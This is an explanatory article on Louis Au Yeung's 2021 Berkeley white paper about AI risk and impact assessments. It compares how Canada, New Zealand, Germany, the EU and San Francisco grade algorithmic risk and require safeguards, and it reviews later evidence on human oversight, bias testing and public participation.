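# Louis Au Yeung's 2021 guidance on AI risk and impact assessments

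## The white paper and the idea of assessing AI risk

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Governments use these assessments to decide how closely to supervise each system. In the summer of 2021 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, published the white paper "Guidance for the Development of AI Risk and Impact Assessments". Its author, Louis Au Yeung, had recently earned a Master of Public Policy from Berkeley's Goldman School. The paper compares assessment frameworks from five jurisdictions and makes six recommendations.

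This description of the paper is based on two published accounts. One is a news story by MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology. The other is the UC Berkeley (2021) submission to a US federal agency, in which six researchers cite the paper several times as "Yeung (2021)".

### The setting in 2021

That agency was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops technical standards and guidance. Congress had passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2021, as FedScoop notes. A provision of the act, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to cover how to develop trustworthy systems, assess whether a system is trustworthy and reduce its risks. Congress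 also wanted case studies and common definitions of terms such as fairness and explainability, and it barred NIST from prescribing particular products.

On 29 July 2021, NIST issued a public request for information to help develop the framework. Its announcement (NIST, 2021) described the planned framework as guidance for people who develop, use and evaluate AI, and set a comment deadline of 19 August. A later notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), extended the deadline to 15 September. The web address of CLTC's page on the white paper contains the date 9 August, which falls within the comment period. According to MeriTalk, CLTC's press release linked the paper to NIST's project. NIST released the first version of its framework on 26 January 2023, according to Newman's *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

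Some governments had started earlier. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and the country's assessment has been compulsory since then, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Federal agencies that have since completed one include the employment and transport departments and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Researchers were also looking for lessons in older kinds of assessment. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) examined impact assessments for the environment, human rights and privacy. It found the model promising for algorithms because an assessment combines a description of harms with a way to identify who must remedy them. It also warned governments against falling back on self-assessment and narrow technical measures.

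### Risk, impact and proportionality

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by a British research institute, defines risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is. The definition doesn't specify whose harm counts. A company may consider harm to its own reputation or revenue, while a regulator considers harm to the people the system affects, so the two can assess the same system and reach different answers.

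An AI impact assessment is a structured account of a system's good and bad effects on people, communities and the environment, whereas a risk assessment covers only possible harms. In practice, people often use the two names interchangeably, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found no common vocabulary. Au Yeung's paper treats them together as formal, structured assessments that characterise the risks of using an AI system and identify safeguards suited to those risks.

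Frameworks of this kind use three more terms. A *risk level* is the grade a system receives in an assessment, which determines the safeguards it needs. A *mitigation measure* is one of those safeguards, such as human review of decisions or testing for bias. *Proportionality* is the principle that safeguards should be stricter when the potential harm is greater.

Proportionality matters because systems with the same error rate can cause very different harm. Suppose one system recommends restaurants, another advises officials on who qualifies for disability benefits, and each is wrong one time in twenty. A diner who gets a bad recommendation has a mediocre dinner, notices at once and goes elsewhere next time. An error in the benefits system may leave someone who cannot work with no income for months, and that person may never learn that software played a part. The harms differ in how bad they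 are, how long they last and how easily anyone can undo them. If a government required outside expert review and a route of appeal for both systems, the recommender would hardly be worth running, but if it required almost nothing of either, benefits applicants would bear the harm.

The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that Canada's Department of Veterans Affairs assessed a benefits system of this general kind, designed to automate support for disability benefit decisions. The factors that separate the two cases also appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the guide to Canada's scored questionnaire. It lists effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, along with the duration and reversibility of the decision.

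Australia decides which uses of AI its policy covers before grading their risk. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), the national AI policy covers any use that will materially influence administrative decisions affecting people, but not incidental uses such as grammar checkers and AI features in internet search. Uses in recruitment, policing, health and education call for particular care but are not automatically high-risk. The grade applies to the use because one language model could power both the restaurant recommender and the benefits system, and a grade for the model alone would miss the differences between them.

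### The steps of an assessment

Frameworks differ in who carries out the assessment and how much of it is compulsory, but the steps are fairly similar. A team describes the system, identifies the people it affects, rates the possible harm, adds safeguards, publishes the result and reviews it later.

In the Australian version, officials begin the description by stating the problem without mentioning AI. They then state what the system is for and list ways of solving the problem without AI. Because these alternatives may be cheaper, safer or more reliable, doing this step honestly can end the project.

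Next the team identifies who could gain or lose from the system. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests a workshop with a diverse group and asks for both direct and indirect stakeholders. For the benefits system, the applicants are obvious, but their dependants and the caseworkers who must explain a refusal are easier to forget. Who takes part affects what the team finds. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the project team ranks the risks in Canada's process, while a panel of patients, doctors and nurses helps rank them in a process designed for Britain's National Health Service.

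Grading turns those concerns into a level. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has a simple method. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood, where 1 means a chance below 5% and 5 a chance above 80%, and again from 1 to 5 for impact, where 5 is catastrophic. The risk score is the product:

risk score = likelihood × impact

A wrongful refusal of benefits with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4 scores 12. A poor restaurant tip with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1 scores 4. One weakness of the method is that a catastrophe that almost never happens (1 × 5) scores the same as a trivial harm that almost always does (5 × 1). Departments therefore have to compare the likelihood and severity with their *risk appetite*, the amount of risk they have agreed to bear, and they may give some kinds of risk extra weight. The scores are also less precise than they look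 because, according to the toolkit, AI projects lack the historical data needed to estimate likelihood. It advises teams to combine measurements with expert judgement.

The timing of the grading also matters. Australian officials first rate *inherent risk*, the risk with only the ordinary controls in place. *Residual risk* is what remains after they add new safeguards. Separating the two stops a team from grading a dangerous system as low-risk because of safeguards it has not yet built.

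The next step is to choose safeguards. The UK toolkit lists four responses to a risk: avoid it, limit it, transfer it to a third party better placed to manage it, or accept it. Canada requires more expert review and human involvement in decisions at higher grades. Its other requirements apply to every system, including a way for people to challenge a decision. If no safeguard is enough, the proper response may be to abandon the system, which the Ada Lovelace Institute includes among the possible outcomes of an assessment.

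In principle, publishing an assessment lets outsiders check it. Canadian departments must post their final results on a public website. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the system that Canada's immigration department uses to triage visa applications, examined one such document. The form had 65 questions about risk, and only nine called for a long written explanation. The rest of the risk section consisted of closed answers, which reveal little about how the department runs the system or about the applicants it affects, so readers may learn the score without learning enough to dispute it.

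The last step is reassessment, which means repeating the exercise after a set time or after the system changes. As the UK toolkit points out, software of this kind has no final version to approve, because developers update models, the incoming data shift and staff find new uses. It is hard to decide when a change is big enough to matter, so many assessors also set a reassessment date in advance.

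### The five frameworks and the six recommendations

Au Yeung compared Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2021, with frameworks from New Zealand, Germany and San Francisco. According to MeriTalk, the comparison looked at which effects each framework covers, including those on human rights and the environment, and how each manages the range of risks.

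The six recommendations are these:

1. Governments should treat the safeguards that all five frameworks emphasise as an essential starting point: human oversight, external review and engagement, documentation, testing for bias and reducing it, telling people when an AI system affects them, and regular monitoring.
2. Assessments should take account of effects on inclusiveness and sustainability, so as to protect society's wider interests and keep marginalised communities from being left behind.
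3. The individuals and communities that AI systems affect should help to design the assessments and set their criteria.
4. Governments should ban particular AI systems whose risks to safety or fundamental values are unacceptable.
5. Organisations should repeat their assessments periodically, so that systems which go on learning still meet the required standards after notable changes.
6. Governments should tie assessments to procurement and purchasing decisions, which would give organisations a reason to use a voluntary framework.

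The paper's clearest early use was in the UC Berkeley submission of 15 September 2021. The six signatories referred NIST to Au Yeung's comparison and advice on procurement. They also cited the paper when they asked NIST to add sustainability and inclusivity to its principles, and to encourage organisations to avoid systems with unacceptable risks. They directly quoted Au Yeung's argument that NIST's earlier privacy framework, also voluntary, was too mild a model because AI systems might cause physical harm or violate fundamental values. The submission shows that the paper reached the agency it was meant for. It is not an independent assessment of the advice, because three of the six signatories worked at CLTC, including Jessica Newman, who led its programme on AI security.

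### What a comparison of frameworks can show

A comparison of this kind is evidence of what officials chose to include. If five frameworks all call for documentation, then officials under quite different legal systems thought it worth asking for and presumably feasible. That is useful to an agency that has no framework yet. It most directly supports the first recommendation, which is based on what the frameworks share.

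The white paper's comparison of five frameworks cannot show that their safeguards worked. In 2021, the EU's proposal had no track record and Canada's directive was two years old. Governments also read one another's drafts, so agreement among the five frameworks may reflect fewer than five independent judgements. To learn whether assessments reduce harm, researchers would have to compare outcomes, such as the rate of wrongful refusals in benefits offices that assessed their software and in similar offices that did not.

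Even a good framework may not produce a good result. Lindsay and Thomas (2025), in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder*, written for the Law Commission of Ontario, stress that the document an assessment produces commits nobody to change anything. They favour such assessments and have helped to build one, but they regard them as one component alongside legislation, audits, oversight bodies and remedies. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise concludes that identifying a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it.

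Two years after Au Yeung wrote, Johnson and Heidari (2023) noted in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* that the existing tools had still received little evaluation, and they ran a small study. They gave 38 university students roles such as product manager or machine-learning scientist, and had teams complete one of three existing assessments for one of two imaginary generative AI systems. Questionnaires before and after gave preliminary evidence that the exercise can change how people see a system's risks and how much responsibility they think AI experts bear for dealing with harm. The results are encouraging but limited, because the participants were students on an AI ethics course and the study measured their opinions of imaginary systems.

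## How five government frameworks grade risk and require safeguards

The five frameworks Au Yeung compares differ in how officials turn a description of a system into a risk grade, and in 2021 only Canada's was binding.

### Canada's levels and points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) covered systems that federal departments used to make or recommend decisions affecting a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applied to services for the public and excluded national security systems and systems still in testing. Before putting a system into use, a department had to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire.

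A decision falls into one of four levels, depending on the size, duration and reversibility of its effects. Level I decisions have little or no effect, and any effect is usually brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and probably short-lived. Level III effects are high, ongoing and hard to reverse, and Level IV effects are very high, permanent and irreversible.

At every level, departments must test for bias, monitor outcomes, consult their lawyers and tell clients how to challenge a decision. Level I adds very little. At Level II, the department must also post a plain-language notice, have at least one qualified expert review the system and give staff documentation on how it works.

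The requirements increase most between Level II and Level III. At Level III, a human must make the final decision, staff must take training courses, the department needs a backup plan, and the deputy head, its most senior civil servant, must approve the system. Anyone who loses a benefit or service must receive an explanation with the decision. Level IV requires two expert reviews instead of one, recurring training, and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. A system with permanent and irreversible effects may go ahead with the Board's approval.

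The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current rules set a system's level by its score on the questionnaire's 65 risk questions, which carry up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points and questions about impact for 52. The rest come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

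Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may take 15% off its risk score:

adjusted score = 0.85 × raw risk score

Under Canada's formula, a project with a raw score between about 51% and 58% therefore drops from Level III to Level II. The formula combines inherent and residual risk into one number, whereas Australia's tool keeps them separate.

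The instructions also require officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question oddly lowers the risk grade. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least, and again before launch, when they should be able to fill some of the gaps.

### New Zealand's matrix

The *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) is a voluntary commitment that government agencies sign. It leaves "algorithm" undefined because a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. Signatories instead use a risk matrix to decide which algorithms deserve attention.

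Using the matrix, an agency rates the likelihood of an unintended harmful outcome as improbable, occasional or probable, and its impact as low, moderate or high. Together these give a risk rating. The agency *could* apply the charter if the rating is low, *should* if it is moderate and *must* if it is high. This was meant to let agencies set aside most of their everyday business rules and start with the high-risk cases.

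Agencies that sign New Zealand's Algorithm Charter make six commitments. They promise to explain how algorithms inform decisions, consult the people affected, understand the limits of their data and manage bias, and have peers review algorithms regularly. They also promise to provide human oversight, including a channel for appeals, and to include a Māori perspective consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The commitments are the same for every algorithm, and the risk rating changes only how firmly they apply. In Canada, by contrast, the rating determines which safeguards a department needs.

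### Germany, the European Union and San Francisco

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the federal government appointed in 2018, proposed a five-level "criticality pyramid" in its opinion of October 2019. Criticality means a system's potential to cause harm, judged by how likely and severe the harm is. Systems at the bottom level need no special rules. The second level adds duties such as publishing a risk assessment, the third adds approval before launch, and the fourth adds closer supervision, such as a live connection that lets a regulator monitor the system. At the fifth level, where the potential for harm is intolerable, the Commission recommended a complete or partial ban.

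The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 also had a top tier of banned practices, but it sorted systems by intended use instead of scoring them. The banned practices were few and included social scoring by public authorities. Providers of systems for a longer list of high-risk uses had to manage risks, document the system, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. Transparency duties applied to chatbots and deepfakes, and most other systems faced no new obligations. A list is harder to manipulate than a score because an agency cannot avoid the requirements by estimating a low likelihood of harm. The drawback is that a list can impose the full set of high-risk requirements on a harmless system and miss a harmful one that nobody thought to include.

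San Francisco developed its Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit in 2018 with Johns Hopkins University's Center for Government Excellence and other partners. Officials use it to rate an algorithm's impact, the appropriateness of its data use, accountability, historic bias and technical bias. Historic bias comes from past unfairness recorded in the data, and technical bias comes from how developers build and train the model. The toolkit suggests specific safeguards for each rating.

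| Framework | Legal force in 2021 | Who is covered | What is graded | Levels | What happens at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding | Federal departments, with exceptions | A system that makes or supports decisions about clients | 4 | Human final decision, two expert reviews and Treasury Board approval |
| New Zealand: Algorithm Charter | Voluntary | Agencies that sign | Likelihood and impact of unintended harm | 3 | The agency must apply the charter's commitments |
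| Germany: criticality pyramid | Recommendation to government | Public bodies and companies | A system's potential for harm | 5 | Complete or partial ban |
| European Union: AI Act proposal | Draft law | Public and private providers and users of AI | The system's intended use | 4 | Ban |
| San Francisco: Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit | Voluntary | Government agencies | Several kinds of risk | A separate rating for each risk | Stronger safeguards for each high-rated risk |

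### Grading a disability benefits system

If a Canadian department bought software that reads disability benefit claims and recommends to an officer which ones to deny, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making would apply despite the officer's role. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists software that recommends approving or denying benefits among its examples of covered systems. A pilot would also be covered if its output contributed to decisions about real claimants.

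The system fits the directive's description of Level III, because a wrongful denial has a high impact that is hard to undo. Under the 2021 rules, the department would first find an expert reviewer, who could come from a university, another government body or a specialist contractor. It would tell claimants through every service channel that software is used in the decision, and publicly explain how the system works and what data trained it. Staff would take courses on the system, and the deputy head would have to approve it. Once the system was running, an officer would make each final decision, and the department would explain every refusal and tell the claimant about any available way to appeal.

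For a claimant with a good case, the officer is the most important of these safeguards, but also a fragile one. If the software is right nineteen times in twenty, an officer with a full caseload may stop checking for errors. Experts in New Zealand warned in the review of that country's charter that people who work with automated recommendations become complacent and rely on them too much. The directive requires a human to decide, but a department could satisfy it with an officer who accepts every recommendation.

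In New Zealand the same system should get a high rating. If an agency handles 1,000 claims a month and the software wrongly recommends denial in 5% of them, that is 50 bad recommendations a month. This fits the charter's description of "probable", which is harm likely to occur often in standard operations. The impact is high because the harm is serious. Both scales are at their maximum, so the agency must apply the charter. It would have to consult claimants, arrange regular peer reviews and offer a way to appeal, but it would not need a human to make the final decision or a senior official to approve the system. Canada's 2021 directive required both but had no general duty to consult the people affected.

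However, the wording of the matrix also allows a different answer. An impact is low if it is "isolated and/or" not serious, and high if it is widespread "and/or" serious. One person's wrongful denial is isolated but serious, so it fits both descriptions. An agency that wanted to avoid the charter's commitments could rate it low.

Canada's points are more precise, but the total may not show why a system received its grade. In an invented example, a benefits system and a system that sorts highly sensitive files each score 32 points on the questions about the project, system, algorithm and type of decision. The benefits system scores another 38 for impact and 25 for data. The file sorter has little effect on anyone's entitlements, so it scores 18 for impact and 45 for data. Both total 95 points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts them at Level III. However, the benefits system mainly needs protection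 against wrongful refusals, while the file sorter mainly needs protection against leaks.

If either department then earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, its adjusted score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. The benefits department would no longer need an officer to make the final decision, because its other safeguards scored well. Impact also has limited weight in the total, since a system with the full 52 points for impact and no others would reach only 31%, which is also Level II.

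San Francisco's method would rate these problems separately. The benefits system would rate high for impact regardless of its data. It might also rate high for historic bias if developers trained it on old decisions by officers who were too quick to reject claims based on mental illness, and high for accountability if the vendor refused to explain the model. The remedy for the first problem is a human decision, for the second different training data, and for the third a different contract. Canada's published results also include the answers behind the total, so readers can recover some of this detail, but the total determines which safeguards are mandatory. A single grade does settle who has to approve the system, whereas with five separate ratings someone still has to decide whether two highs and three lows are acceptable.

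### Canada since 2021

Canada has revised its directive repeatedly. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) took effect on 25 April 2023 and extended the rules to internal services such as hiring and security screening. Departments now had to publish the AIA and the expert review's findings before launch. New systems had until 25 October 2023 to comply, and existing ones until 25 April 2024. The amended text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, also introduced Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a system's effects differ by gender and other characteristics. For the benefits system, that could reveal whether the software treats people with some disabilities worse than people with others.

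The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat began a fourth review in 2024. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve every AIA and confirm compliance in a summary for the Secretariat before launch. It also proposed notice to clients at Level I, a list of unacceptable uses, and that departments no longer be allowed to replace the expert review by publishing a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, whose referees were unlikely to examine the ethics as well as the technology. Government slides hosted by NAPPO, a North American plant-health organisation, date the resulting updates to June 2025. The final text evidently kept at least part of the plan, since the current AIA guide tells departments to approve their assessments as well as update them. *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a blog post by the digital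 services company Button, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems.

The questionnaire also grew, from 51 risk questions and 34 on safeguards in late 2024 to 65 and 41 in May 2026. The proposed additions included questions on whether the system worked for people with different disabilities and whether any of its variables were proxies for characteristics such as race.

There is little evidence on how well departments comply with the rules. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*, a news report from before the 2023 amendments, found that departments had completed only two formal assessments. Departments have since completed more, but law professor Scassa noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the assessments meant for the government's open data portal are there. The directive also has large gaps in coverage. It applies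 to about 97 institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax collector, whereas New Zealand's tax department has signed the charter.

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a public list of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems serve internal users. Many of these lie outside the directive because they make no decisions about anyone's rights, so dividing the number of published AIAs by 409 would give a misleading compliance rate. The register fields that the researchers name do not include an impact level. The researchers also found that entries give some detail about the technology but little about the discretion and training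 of the staff who work with it, so a reader could learn that the benefits software exists but not how often officers overrule it.

### New Zealand since 2021

After the charter's first year, the consultancy Taylor Fry interviewed 25 agencies and experts and surveyed others for the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). Taylor Fry found almost universal support for the charter, which by then had 27 signatories. Several agencies had listed their algorithms and rated their risk, and the Ministry of Justice had published its list with the ratings.

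Most agencies, especially those with advanced algorithms, considered the matrix simplistic and of limited use, and some used their own tools instead. Some worried that it was too easy to "game" because agencies rate themselves. When agencies once shared case studies, some concluded that a colleague had underrated an important algorithm. An expert pointed out that the matrix considers only the impact on New Zealanders, although the Department of Conservation might use algorithms that affect the natural environment. Canada's levels already included effects on ecosystems, and the review suggested Canada's questionnaire as a possible model for a more detailed tool.

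New Zealand released its algorithm impact assessment toolkit in December 2023. More than two years later, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) reported in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* that no agency had published a completed assessment. They sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups, judged two complete, including the toolkit, and found that two more had advanced mainly through the work of others. They found no public evidence of progress on the remaining three, which include a public register and an oversight body, although the government has promised an AI register by 2027. In December 2025 they searched the signatories' websites and found a full list of algorithms at only one agency, still the Ministry of Justice.

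The finding covers only publication, since agencies may have completed assessments and kept them private. Even so, outsiders cannot check whether a benefits system received the right rating. Agencies have signed the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* more readily than they have published assessments. Its web page now lists 29 signatories, including the Ministry of Social Development, which runs the country's welfare benefits.

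### The other three frameworks

The European proposal became law as the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The final text kept the tiers and added rules for general-purpose AI models. It also added Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty would cover an agency with our benefits software.

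The duties start in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Scott's (2025) report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rights assessments. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a benefits agency may not have to carry out the assessment in December 2026, even though the start date in the original law will have passed.

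Germany never enacted the criticality pyramid, and the AI Act now covers many of the same issues with fewer risk levels. San Francisco's toolkit was voluntary, and it is unclear whether city departments still use it.

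## What an assessment should require

Five of Au Yeung's six recommendations concern what an assessment should contain. MeriTalk's account gives the white paper's reason for each in a sentence or less. Most of the detailed arguments for and against them come from campaigners and other researchers.

### The shared safeguards

Au Yeung starts from the six safeguards that all five frameworks share: human oversight, external review, documentation, bias testing, notice and monitoring. This agreement doesn't show that the safeguards work. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) mapped 16 frameworks, nine of them from government agencies, and described their effectiveness as unclear. A list of shared safeguards also leaves out any safeguard that even one framework lacks. Of the 11 mapped frameworks that stated their principles, ten included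 fairness but only five included contestability, which is a person's ability to challenge a decision. Au Yeung's six safeguards don't include contestability, although a person claiming benefits may need a way to appeal more than they need notice.

Human oversight has been studied the most, and much of the evidence is discouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could keep or repay borrowed money. Gaudeul and colleagues used the results to train models to predict who would be a good worker or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other things, and favoured men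 and Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair model or no advice, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed both kinds equally often. Those without advice tended to favour women, those with the generic model favoured men, and those with the fair model favoured neither. Bias by nationality remained even with the fair model. The professionals chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model graded that person two points higher, so they didn't accept every recommendation. But departing from the advice didn't remove the discrimination, and those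 with advice earned no more than those without it. The stakes were low, with average earnings of about €4 to €6, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how an officer would treat a real claimant.

The findings on judges are more mixed. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts and algorithms, judges in one trial followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own. Another study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Adding a person therefore sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, depending on who the person is and what information they have that the software lacks.

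Experience doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment described in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), AI recommendations changed how much evidence reviewers wanted before deciding, and experts were as susceptible as novices. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

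One remedy is to hide the system's recommendation from the officer. *Is This Not Enough?* reports that Canada's visa triage system automatically approves some applicants' eligibility but refuses nobody, and that the department's assessment states that officers don't see the system's rules or analysis. This protects officers' independence but also prevents them from correcting the analysis.

Another remedy is to define the overseer's job properly. The hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has overseers check individual applicants, the system's results for whole groups, and signs of discrimination. It also names the conditions in which the software is likely to fail, such as poor audio in a recorded interview. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly concludes from the experiment in Italy and Germany that organisations should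 monitor outcomes and give staff guidance on when to overrule the software.

Amsterdam tried all six safeguards on one system. Its welfare office hoped that software called Smart Check would replace the caseworkers who select benefit applications for investigation. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. The first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers changed the weight of cases in the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. In the Dutch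 government's Algorithm Register, the city listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

The city then had both the model and caseworkers review nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It also flagged more people than planned and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

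The model had passed its bias test and outside experts had approved it, but monitoring showed that it failed in use. Documentation also helped, because the city's release of the model and its data let journalists discover that it wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had never checked. One case isn't enough to rank the safeguards, but it is a good reason not to cut the monitoring budget. It also shows why a baseline matters. The city had found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so cancelling Smart Check returned applicants to a process with a similar bias.

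The value of external review depends on what the reviewers examine. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visa triage model and praised its simplicity, but looked mainly at the modelling rather than at how officers make decisions. Lindsay and Thomas consider external review necessary for high-risk systems. They warn that commercial reviewers may lack independence, and they also want some government oversight.

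### Inclusiveness and sustainability

Inclusiveness and sustainability, the subjects of Au Yeung's second recommendation, are both vague terms, so an assessor needs something to count.

One measure of inclusiveness is the difference in error rates between groups. Amsterdam compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group for investigation. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that equal rates for large groups can hide unequal rates within them. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of 100 migrant women, 2 of 100 migrant men, 2 of 100 other women and 10 of 100 other men. The rate is 6% for women, for men, for migrants and for non-migrants, yet a migrant woman is five times as likely as a migrant man to be wrongly flagged. Testing every combination of traits would expose such gaps, but the groups soon become too small for reliable figures.

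Sustainability can borrow a method from environmental assessment, which Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, describe as a comparison with a baseline:

impact = expected level with the project − expected level without it

For a river, the level might be the concentration of a pollutant. For benefits software, it could be the electricity and water that the computers use in a year, minus what the office would otherwise use to process the same claims. The baseline is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. An agency that rents its model may not know how much electricity and water the computers use either. Berrick (2024) consulted more than 60 companies for *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* and found that many struggled to get the information they needed from outside suppliers.

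The main objection to detailed requirements is overload. Some of the organisations that Lindsay and Thomas consulted feared that such requirements would deter innovation or not suit their circumstances. The worry has some basis. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, extracted 382 questions from five existing frameworks and still had 245 after merging and revising them. For 90-minute interviews with eight project teams, they picked only three to five questions on each of eight ethical principles. At that pace, the full set would take roughly 9 to 15 hours. Lee, Perera and colleagues also warn that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking.

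But a long form can ask its questions in stages, so its length is not necessarily a reason to drop a subject. Lee and colleagues arrange their questions in three levels, from general to detailed. With that structure, a small office could give a rough figure for energy use and go on to the detailed questions only if the figure were high. The principle of human, social and environmental wellbeing is hardly controversial, since Xia and colleagues found it in all 11 frameworks in their study that stated principles.

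### Who decides what counts as an impact

Au Yeung's third recommendation is that affected people should help design assessments and set their criteria. Metcalf and colleagues argue for this more fully by distinguishing a harm, which happens to people, from an impact, which an assessor records. Illness from polluted water is a harm, while the measured level of the pollutant is an impact that stands in for it. Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, call choosing this substitute an ethical decision that puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'. If the people who write the form choose badly, a team can answer every question honestly and still miss the harm. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that affected communities and several kinds of experts should settle the categories together. They add that assessment produces accountability only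 if an institution has the power to demand changes.

Canada's visa triage system shows how far an impact rating can be from people's experience. The department's assessment rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications. *Is This Not Enough?* compared the assessment with posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. One woman was expecting a baby in November and wanted her parents there to help, but they had already been refused visas once. Other posters compared waiting times of 270 to 400 days. The posts show that waiting is a serious burden, which the assessment barely accounts for. They can't show that the software delayed or harmed anyone, since officers make every refusal and people with problems are more likely to post.

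Participation takes time and money. WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025) describes a research project that held sessions in seven countries with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination. That is about 24 people per country for a single use of AI, and a department with dozens of systems could hardly do the same for each. Au Yeung asks for participation in designing the assessment, which is cheaper because a government can do it once for many systems.

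Consultation can also fail because officials are free to ignore the answer. In autumn 2021, Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. After three meetings, the city had cut the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on. The project's manager thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That may be true, but people who can improve a project without being able to stop it lack the power that Metcalf and colleagues consider essential.

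A veto would raise a different problem, since 15 people can't speak for the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. Elected councillors would have had more legitimacy to decide, but they learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The city could have answered the committee's objection in writing and then put the project to a vote.

### Bans and the rights objection

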